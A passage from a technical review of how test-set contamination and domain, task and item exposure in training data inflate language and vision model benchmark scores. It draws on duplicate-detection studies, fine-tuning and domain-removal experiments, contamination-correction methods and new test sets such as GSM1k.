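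Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they sampled little of the pretraining data and the first judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate. But the figures could also be too high. If one duplicate among 100 candidates is enough to count a problem as duplicated, a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs would find a false duplicate for about 63% of the problems (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The human check covered 190 pairs, too few to rule out a 1% error rate, although the second judge should have caught some of the mistakes.

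The single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP items but only 28.4% of CodeForces problems. False alarms barely affect this measure, so the MBPP result is solid, but the true share for CodeForces is less certain. For tasks as simple as flattening a list, however, the MBPP result may show little more than that the training data covers beginners' Python.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic-grid puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, even though the Olmo team reported a ZebraLogic score. The team has since corrected the error.

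### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how such duplicates affect scores. They split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on copies or synthetic semantic duplicates of one half, with step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then tested Olmo on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark that tests a similar skill. The table shows accuracy in percent. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, it includes only one of several versions of the semantic duplicates.

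| Benchmark (control) | Extra training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
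| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. A semantic duplicate of an item has the same logic but a different story. Training on duplicates of 125 mysteries raised accuracy on the other 125 by about 20 points, while accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, stayed about the same. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains that extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

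The lack of change in the control scores is weak evidence, as they acknowledge. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show a real improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control, because it consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

After training on exact copies of half the MuSR mysteries, the model did only 0.6 points better on that half than on the other. Item exposure therefore contributed almost nothing to the gain of about 21 points. The gain came from task exposure and exposure to a very narrow domain, through practice on 125 puzzles of the same kind with worked solutions. The quality of the solutions also mattered, since accuracy rose only to about 82% with GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher.

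The training items may not have needed to be duplicates, since new mysteries from the same generator might have worked just as well. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that topical similarity cannot explain the gains, because training on the most similar non-duplicates in Olmo's corpus barely helped. For MuSR, however, they found nothing in the searched data that resembled its puzzles, so even the closest non-duplicates were not very similar. The comparison therefore rules out a benefit from loosely related text, but not from new puzzles of the same type.

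MBPP gave a different result. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, as expected from exposure to specific items. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the seen half, 7.2 on the unseen half and 11.7 on the HumanEval control. The model seems to have learned something about writing short Python functions that helped on both benchmarks. The 7.2-point gain is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but shallow generalisation should not raise the control score.

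Training on exact copies improved accuracy on both halves of ZebraLogic, but semantic duplicates hardly helped. One version of the duplicates, with reordered clues, changed categories and reworded text, lowered accuracy to about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that these changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. Olmo 3 had also already trained on about half of the benchmark, so the halves are not cleanly seen and unseen.

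### An estimated natural rate

A set of duplicates on its own is a much stronger dose than a model would meet in ordinary training. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated how common duplicates are. For a typical MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, which gives

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000 training examples.

They then fine-tuned three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. In the contaminated runs, they replaced 500 of these examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four per item. After ten passes over the data, accuracy on the unseen half was as follows.

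| Model | Before | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | Difference from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

The differences are statistically significant for all three models, though least clearly for Olmo. Olmo's clean and contaminated versions were indistinguishable on the unseen half after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean version getting worse. For the two Qwen models, exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half about as much as semantic duplicates did.

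The experiment's duplication rate is "natural" only in a limited sense. It comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks have many duplicates, but the experiment applies it to MuSR, which had none in the data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched. CodeForces problems had only a few each. Each MuSR mystery had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, but all 125 mysteries were duplicated in the same training set, so murder mysteries made up 5% of it. A web corpus is unlikely to contain such a large share of one type of puzzle.

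Spiesberger and colleagues add that exposure during short fine-tuning may work differently from exposure during long pretraining. The direction of the error is unclear. Closed corpora are larger and contain more deliberately reworded text than Olmo's, so they may contain more duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also stress that their results mean benchmark gains are "confounded", not illusory. They consider the objection that generalisation to unfamiliar tasks may matter less in practice if developers can bring all common tasks into the training distribution. They reply that researchers should then say openly that they no longer keep training and test data separate. They also argue that filling in gaps between familiar examples may still not be equivalent to generalising beyond them.

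### Giving every model the same task data

Task exposure can also distort comparisons between models. If one developer's training data included many murder puzzles and another's did not, the first developer's model may score higher on MuSR without being better at reasoning in general. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and say it confounds both evaluation and emergence (the apparent arrival of new abilities as models grow).

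Fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before testing them can help show whether one model's lead comes from earlier training on the task. Suppose model A scores 70% at labelling the sentiment of sentences about films, and model B scores 60%. If both reach 80% after fine-tuning on the same labelled reviews, A's lead probably came from earlier training at labelling sentiment. If they reach 85% and 75%, the lead probably came from something else.

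Neither outcome is conclusive. Scores can also converge because both models are near the maximum score, or because fine-tuning overrides useful differences from pretraining, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments. The method also equalises only training on the task. A few thousand labelled reviews can teach both models what the labels mean, but if A was pretrained on a billion tokens of film criticism and B was not, A keeps that advantage.

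The MuSR runs contain a small comparison of this kind, although Spiesberger and colleagues did not design them for it. After clean fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B led Olmo-3-7B by 12.3 points on the unseen half. Training both models on the same mysteries raised each score by 11.4 points and left the gap unchanged, so a lack of such training probably does not explain Olmo's lower score. The comparison uses one benchmark and 125 items, so the uncertainty is several points.

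### Measuring the effect and correcting for it

Two studies from 2026 try to turn such experiments into tools. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh of the overlap measures above) uses tasks that nobody can solve without leaked information. Each is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model chooses from four candidates for that value, and a private list specifies which one is correct. A model without leaked information should therefore be right 25% of the time.

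Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model. Adapter A was trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and adapter B on the answers to the other half. Singh measured the effect of exposure by comparing the two adapters on the same task and averaging the difference over all tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Across 2,048 tasks and two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Rewording the tasks hardly changed these gains. When tables and fields were renamed, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points.

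The design gives a clean causal estimate of how much a model benefits from seeing an arbitrary fact 64 times, but not of how much exposure adds when the model could also have worked out the answer, as it can with most film sentences. Singh says explicitly that the figures do not describe ordinary web-scale contamination, and they also depend on settings he chose for each model, such as sampling temperature and adapter scale.

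Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test items on purpose, at known rates. The developers can then learn what a memorised item looks like in their own model, and use this to correct its score. The most generally useful of their formulas is

corrected score = average over items of [p · c + (1 − p) · y]

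where y is 1 if the model answered the item correctly and 0 if not, p is the estimated probability that the model trained on the item, and c is the estimated probability that it would have answered correctly without that exposure. Suppose the model answers an item correctly, with p = 0.9 and c = 0.3. The item then counts as 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37 of a correct answer. The estimate of p comes from how confidently the model predicts the item's text, calibrated on the inserted items. The estimate of c comes from another language model's confidence in the correct answer.

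Wei and colleagues tested the formula on the Hubble models, which come in pairs. Both models in a pair train on the same corpus, but one also receives test items, in up to 256 copies each. Its corrected score should match the other model's score. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the items had been in the training data.

| Which items were inserted | Copies | Error without correction | Error with correction |
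|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 15.4 |

Correction works well when the leak is random and heavy. It does more harm than good when the leaked items were easy, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. It leaves about half the error when the leaked items were hard. Developers rarely know which case applies.

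A single copy had little effect in a model trained on 500 billion tokens. An error of 1.8 points over the whole test corresponds to at most about 6 points on the inserted items. Wei and colleagues also tried an earlier method from Singh and colleagues, which picks the cut-off between clean and contaminated items by looking for a large apparent gain. With single copies, its error was 7.4 points, much worse than no correction. This supports the suspicion that choosing the cut-off this way exaggerates the effect of light contamination.

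Ten inserted items were enough to calibrate a simple estimate of p, so spiking need not use up much of a benchmark. But only developers who plan it before training can use it, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on exact copies.

Wei and colleagues also disagree with Spiesberger and colleagues about what needs correcting. If training on some test items makes the model better at others, Wei and colleagues count the improvement as generalisation and leave it in the score. In the MuSR experiment with exact copies, removing only the advantage on seen items would lower the score on the seen half by 0.6 points and leave a gain of about 21. Spiesberger and colleagues would treat most of that gain as inflation, unless scores on a good control benchmark also rose. The choice between the two depends on whether MuSR is supposed to measure skill at its own type of mystery or reasoning more broadly.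 The skill may be real, but after such training the unseen mysteries are in-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, which matters for any claim about OOD robustness.

### The domain is present in both conditions

Let A(d, i) be a model's accuracy on a test, where d is 1 if its training data included other text from the test domain and 0 if not, and i is 1 if they included the test items and 0 if not. Most of the experiments above estimate

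effect of item exposure = A(1, 1) − A(1, 0)

The effect of domain exposure, A(1, 0) − A(0, 0), cancels out of these comparisons because both sides had that exposure. In Magar and Schwartz's experiment, the model was trained on 1,000 other labelled film sentences before it was exposed to either half of the test. In the Hubble pairs, both models were trained on the same web text about MMLU's subjects. The domain effect could therefore be large even if the item effect in these experiments is small.

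Kocyigit and colleagues report a result for the unusual case A(0, 1), where the training data contains the test items but not their domain. Inserting test translations had no measurable effect for languages with no other text in the pretraining data. The effect appeared only once the corpus represented the language well enough, and above that level it was larger for language pairs that the model translated poorly. A language is an extreme example of a domain, but the finding suggests that exposure to the items and exposure to the domain interact. If so, one cannot split a score into a fixed number of points for each.

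Accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR is the closest to a measure of a domain effect, because it shows how much training on 125 puzzles raises accuracy on others of the same kind. But those puzzles came with worked solutions and were concentrated at the end of training, whereas film criticism in a web corpus is mostly unlabelled and scattered among trillions of other tokens. Training a model on more film criticism when it has already seen plenty would reveal little about A(0, 0), because measuring that requires pretraining a model without any.

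## Experiments that take a domain out of the training data

To test the effect of removing a domain from the pretraining data, researchers have to decide what belongs to the domain, find all of it in the corpus, and pay for at least two training runs, one with the domain and one without it. The clearest case comes from images, because drawings are fairly easy to tell from photographs.

### Removing near copies of test images

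CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captioned web images to match pictures with captions. It classifies a new picture by choosing the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a dog", fits best, so it needs no fine-tuning for the test.

CLIP recognises the drawings in ImageNet Sketch and the paintings, cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R much better than models trained on ImageNet's photographs do. Both tests are out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet. But CLIP's training images come from the web, which contains many drawings, including some from the tests.

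Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether near copies of the test images explain CLIP's advantage. A CLIP model trained on LAION's collection of about 400 million captioned images correctly classified 35% of sketches with nothing similar in the collection, and up to 69% of those with a copy in it. This correlation has the same weakness as the corpus searches above, because a sketch with many close matches may simply be a typical drawing of a common object.

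They therefore changed the training data. They started with the roughly 200 million LAION images that remained after they removed near duplicates. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. For ImageNet Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images. They also added ImageNet's training images to the remaining web data, so that each test image would be as close to the web data as to ImageNet, and no closer.

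Deleting the near copies from the training data lowered accuracy on ImageNet Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet that is equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet Sketch, so near copies explain only about 5 points of a roughly 36-point lead. On ImageNet-R, deleting the near copies lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

This result rules out one simple version of the coverage view, but not the view itself, because the procedure left other sketches in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed the most similar sketches of dogs but left the sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues note this, and explain that removing every sketch would require a nearly perfect classifier and a decision about whether things like tattoos and small drawings on objects in photographs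 count as sketches.

### Training only on photographs

A team with many of the same members later built such a classifier. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, proceeded as follows:

1. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images, and 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A picture counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Collages and photographs with large stylised elements counted as ambiguous.
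2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images and set strict thresholds. Of the validation images that the classifier accepted as natural, 98% really were.
3. They ran the classifiers on all 200 million images and kept 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They set the rest aside.
4. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several of them turned out to mix photographs and renditions.

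Only 41% of the natural images in the validation set passed the strict threshold, so filtering removed most photographs along with the drawings. The collection of 200 million images was large enough to allow this loss.

The classifiers also showed that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's pruned training set, more than 11 million images, still consisted of renditions, so that study had not tested a model trained without drawings.

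Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on the 57 million natural images, and on comparison sets of the same size. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Natural, standard tests | Renditions, standard tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |
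| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |

On the standard tests, the model trained only on natural images recognised about half as many renditions as the model trained on the random sample, though the two were almost equally good on photographs. Cleaning the tests widened the gap, because some of the "renditions" that the natural-image model had got right were photographs.

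The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, so the model trained with 13 million renditions gives a clearer comparison. Replacing photographs in the training data with those renditions raised accuracy on cleaned renditions from 17.8% to 40.8% and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Domain exposure therefore added about 23 points, more than half of the final score. Some of this gain is item exposure, because nobody removed near copies of the test images from the renditions, but the earlier study suggests that they account for only a small part.

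The disadvantage was also stable from 4 million to 57 million training images. Across that range, a model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as its counterpart on most rendition tests. Its effective robustness was much lower for renditions but about the same for shifts between kinds of photograph. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining can help a lot on drawings but left open whether the models had seen drawings before, which matters a great deal, at least for CLIP.

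### What the photographs still taught

The abstract of *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* calls CLIP's OOD generalisation an "illusion", which is stronger than the results justify. A model trained on photographs still recognised 17.8% of the cleaned renditions, far more than it would by guessing among hundreds of classes.

Some of that 17.8% may come from exposure. At 98% precision, about 1.1 million of the 57 million "natural" images would be ambiguous or renditions. Precision on a separate sample was 95%, which would raise that number to nearly 3 million. The experiment could therefore overstate transfer from photographs.

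Further training runs suggest that exposure and transfer work together. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained models on different mixes of natural images and renditions, such as drawings. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Apparently, models learn features from natural images that are useful for renditions, and need only a modest number of renditions to use them. Kocyigit and colleagues found a similar interaction in translation. Adding test items to the training data raised scores only if the model had already been trained on some text in that language.

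A small share of the training data can therefore have a large effect, much larger than the worst case in the mixture bound suggests. The 23 points are also specific to this mix, since the same 13 million renditions would probably have made less difference with fewer photographs.

The results come from one small version of CLIP and one kind of shift. The models scored below 40% on photographs, whereas CLIP trained on all 200 million images scores about 62% on ImageNet's standard validation set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger datasets, which the stable ratio supports, and for other domains. They did not add a third domain, such as satellite images, to test whether more variety of any kind would help with drawings.

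There is also reason to expect a weaker effect in text. A line drawing of a dog shares almost no texture with a photograph of one, so a model that relies on texture has little information for recognizing it. But a film review shares most of its words with a kettle review, including "disappointing" and "excellent". Text experiments are needed to show how much this overlap matters.

### Taking sources out of the Pile

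Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a comparable experiment on text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They divided the 22 sources of the Pile into nine groups and pretrained nine models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on all but one group. They fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions to teach it the task, then tested it on 27 question-answering datasets sorted into categories. According to the published settings, every model trained for the same number of steps, covering about 185 billion tokens, so other text replaced whatever they removed.

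The table shows the change in average F1 score relative to a model trained on the whole Pile, apparently in percent, for five of the nine groups.

| Removed | Share of the Pile | Wikipedia questions | Web questions | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | −5.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | −6.3 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
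| Academic papers | 13% | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| PubMed | 15% | −0.3 | −3.0 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2 | −6.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |

The result for PubMed, a collection of biomedical articles, roughly fits the coverage view. Removing PubMed lowered performance on biomedical questions more than removing any other group did, but it lowered performance on common-sense questions, which the table leaves out, just as much. The other results fit less well. Removing books lowered performance on questions about Wikipedia text more than removing Wikipedia did. Performance on academic questions fell most without Common Crawl and rose slightly without the academic papers.

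Longpre and colleagues suggest that plenty of academic text remains after the academic sources are removed, because Common Crawl and books cover so many topics. That is likely, but the "academic" labels are also misleading. The "academic" sources are research papers in fields such as physics and philosophy, along with descriptions of health research grants. Most of the "academic" tests are school exams, including one for elementary science. A model doesn't need research papers to answer school exam questions, so removing these sources didn't remove the domain of those tests.

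The biomedical category has a similar problem. Three of its four datasets are school science tests that are also counted in the academic category. The fourth, BioASQ, consists of questions about passages from PubMed abstracts and probably accounts for much of the drop. Removing PubMed may have removed those passages too, so the drop may reflect lost exposure to the test items as well as to the domain.

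Each model was also trained only once. Removing Wikipedia raised scores on contrast sets by 7.2 points, which is hard to explain except as chance, so differences of two or three points in the table may also be chance. The large effect of removing Common Crawl is more believable, because scores fell in all seven categories. But Common Crawl is also the largest and most varied source, and removing it takes out a quarter of the training data, so it is hard to say which domain the model then lacks.

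### Taking toxic text out of C4

Another experiment by Longpre and colleagues is closer to the sentiment example, because it tests text classification and removes documents by content instead of source. They scored every document in C4 for toxicity with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a model on the remainder. They then fine-tuned the model on each of several labelled datasets to recognise toxic text. Their results are AUCs out of 100, so 50 is chance.

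| Test | All of C4 | After the strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| Toxigen | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 82.1 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 75.6 |

The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, but the smaller amount of text does not explain the losses. A filter for low-quality text removed 54% and left the model slightly better at recognising toxicity. In another table, the scores of what appears to be the same unfiltered model differ from those above by up to 1.9 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. By that standard, the losses on DynaHate are too large to be chance, though those on the first two tests could be.

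A model pretrained on little toxic text could therefore still learn from labelled examples to recognise ordinary cases. It did worse on DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers. These results are better evidence of transfer than the photographs gave, but unlike CLIP, the model was fine-tuned on toxic text from the test's own domain. The toxicity classifier also makes mistakes, so some toxic text surely remained in the corpus.

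### How well a model predicts text it has never seen

Other researchers have measured how well models predict text from a domain left out of the training data. They usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained small language models on eight domains, with separate weights for each domain in part of the network. To test the effect of removing a domain, they retrained the model from scratch eight times, each time replacing one domain with old books from Project Gutenberg.

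| Missing domain | Perplexity with the domain | Perplexity without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court opinions | 8.9 | 22.7 | 2.6 |
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 30.4 | 2.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 20.5 | 43.0 | 2.1 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 51.3 | 1.5 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 25.0 | 1.3 |
| Web documents | 20.9 | 25.4 | 1.2 |

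Without product reviews in its training data, the model typically gave the next word of a review about half the probability it otherwise would have. That is a large drop, but its perplexity of 43 was still far better than the roughly 50,000 it would get by guessing uniformly among the tokens in its vocabulary, so most of what a model needs to predict a review is evidently ordinary English.

Performance on web documents fell least, probably because the other seven domains contain much of the same material. Gururangan and colleagues found direct signs of this overlap when they used the full model to estimate which domain a text came from. It attributed Reddit comments about 80% to Reddit, 11% to web documents and 8% to news. It divided Yelp reviews, which were not in the training data, among product reviews, web documents and Reddit. The training data without Amazon reviews therefore probably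 still contained some reviews, from Reddit and elsewhere, and a model trained on no reviews might do worse.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, compared whole corpora instead. Their benchmark, Paloma, measures perplexity on 546 domains, from single subreddits to programming languages. They trained six 1-billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus, and kept almost everything else the same. For most of the benchmark, they also limited item exposure by removing any training document that shared a paragraph of at least 13 tokens with the test text.

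Three of the corpora came entirely from Common Crawl, and the models trained on them did extremely badly in a few domains. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from the preprint site arXiv. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give only about 50,000, so the model must often have given high probability to the wrong tokens.

The same model had a perplexity of 14 on another collection of academic papers, so a lack of scientific text in its training data doesn't explain the arXiv result. The arXiv papers contained the LaTeX code for typesetting formulas, and the other collection had gone through different processing. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that the cleaning of Common Crawl had filtered out some kinds of text completely. Evidently, a model can predict text in one format poorly even when its training corpus covers the subject well.

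A film-review benchmark could hide the same difference. Training a model on thousands of complete reviews might not make SST-2's short, isolated sentences familiar to it, whereas training it on many one-line verdicts about other things might.

Perplexity is also a poor indicator of accuracy. A model could be bad at predicting the next word of a film review and still correctly classify the review as negative. Magnusson and colleagues found that lower perplexity was associated with better task scores for some of their sources and with worse scores for others.

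### Filtering out a subject

Safety researchers remove domains from the training data to build models that lack dangerous knowledge, and their experiments also show how this affects accuracy on the missing subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filtered models did worse on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The filter might also have removed quiz-like text and left the models unused to multiple-choice questions, so the researchers gave models extra multiple-choice practice that excluded documents that might teach the missing biology. The practice made little difference, and they concluded that the lower scores most likely reflected a lack of knowledge from missing domain exposure rather than missing task exposure.

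*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medicine from the training data, and compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical tokens inside them. In a test close to text classification, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal features of small models to sort medical preprints by subfield. Features from models trained with token filtering were substantially worse for this than those from models trained with document filtering or no filtering. Removing a domain can therefore damage the features a classifier needs, as well as the model's factual knowledge. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

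Performance also worsens on neighbouring subjects. *DETER* (2026) used a stronger method that actively suppresses medicine during pretraining. Performance on biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, worsened less than on medicine but far more than on general subjects.

These studies show that a model can't learn facts its training data doesn't cover. If no document states the dose of a drug, for example, a model can't work it out from its general command of English. Sentiment classification depends much less on particular facts, so removing film reviews from the training data might only slightly reduce a model's skill at classifying them, whereas removing medical text might eliminate most of its medical knowledge.

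### Why text domains are harder to separate

None of these text experiments is as clean as the photograph experiment. Longpre and colleagues removed sources but left the same subjects elsewhere in the corpus. Gururangan and colleagues measured perplexity, and the filtering studies mostly tested knowledge. A comparable text study would have to remove one domain wherever it occurs and then measure accuracy at a skill the model could also learn from other domains.

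Removing a domain from text is harder than removing a style from images, partly because a picture usually has one style throughout, while a document can change subject from one sentence to the next. A newspaper page may have a film review beside the football results, for example, and a filter that removes whole documents has to discard the football results or keep the review. Filtering single tokens avoids that choice, but the filter then has to classify much smaller pieces of text.

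The problem is worse for rare domains. Renditions were at least 8% of LAION, so 98% purity was a real improvement. Suppose film criticism is 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The corpus is already 99.9% free of it before filtering, so the useful measure is the share of the criticism that the filter finds. A filter that found 95% of those 10 billion tokens would leave 500 million, about a sixth of BERT's pretraining corpus. The image experiments suggest that even a little exposure can help a model considerably when it has plenty of related data.

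The boundary of a text domain is also partly a matter of choice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mostly defined medicine by the topics in three sets of medical test questions, and counted virology and human physiology as medicine but other biology as a separate subject. Anyone removing film criticism would similarly have to decide whether it includes reviews of television series, plot summaries, interviews with directors, and a friend's message that the ending was a let-down. A narrow definition would leave in the training data most of the text that teaches a model how people talk about films. A broad definition that covered all opinions about stories would also remove reviews of novels and plays, and their absence could then explain any loss of accuracy.

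## New and rewritten test items in familiar domains

Researchers can test a model on new items without access to its training data or extra training runs. If a researcher writes a hundred sentences about films today, no model trained before today can have memorised them. But the model may still have been trained on millions of film reviews and on labelling sentiment. New items from a familiar domain therefore remove item exposure but not domain or task exposure.

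### Three tests of one model

Suppose a model and a group of people label three sets of sentences. All the scores are invented.

| Test | What the model's training data contained | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old film sentences | The items, the domain and the task | 95% | 94% |
| New film sentences | The domain and the task | 92% | 93% |
| New sentences from an unfamiliar domain | The task only | 84% | 89% |

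The model scores 3 points lower on the new film sentences than on the old ones, and another 8 points lower in the unfamiliar domain. If all three sets were equally hard, the 3-point drop would be the benefit of having seen the old test items, and the 8-point drop would be the effect of leaving a domain the model knows. The 84% it still scores in the unfamiliar domain would show how well its skill transfers.

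The sets are unlikely to be equally hard. Difficulty cancelled out in the training experiments above because every model was given the same test, but here one model is scored on different tests. The people had never seen any of the sentences, but they also lose 1 point and then another 4. Subtracting their losses from the model's leaves 2 points for item exposure and 4 for the change of domain. This correction is rough, because what is hard for people is not always hard for a model.

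A new test also needs the same mix of items as the original. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, reweighted the existing items in four benchmarks, including ANLI and HellaSwag. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and some models' rankings by up to five places. A new test with the same kinds of items in different proportions could therefore show a gap unrelated to exposure.

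### A second set of school maths problems

Most researchers have compared only the first two rows of the table. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of new problems that imitates GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the problems. They asked each writer for a problem with a certain number of steps, showed three GSM8K problems of about that length, and banned chatbots. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The team removed another 170 to keep the answers about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

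People could hardly tell GSM8K and GSM1k problems apart. When they saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference between the sets for two models whose training data predated GSM8K, but this check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2 XL, solved less than 1% of either set.

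They then tested more than 60 models. The table shows the accuracy of some of them, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
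| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

The standard error of a gap is between 1 and 2 points for most of these models, so a small gap in a single model is weak evidence. But nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The strongest models of the time did not show this pattern.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models show little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They favour the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. High accuracy also limits the possible gap, since a model that would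 solve 93% of the problems without having seen them can gain at most 7 points from exposure.

A gap also doesn't mean that a model has only memorised answers. Phi-2 lost about 6 points on the new problems but still solved just over half of them.

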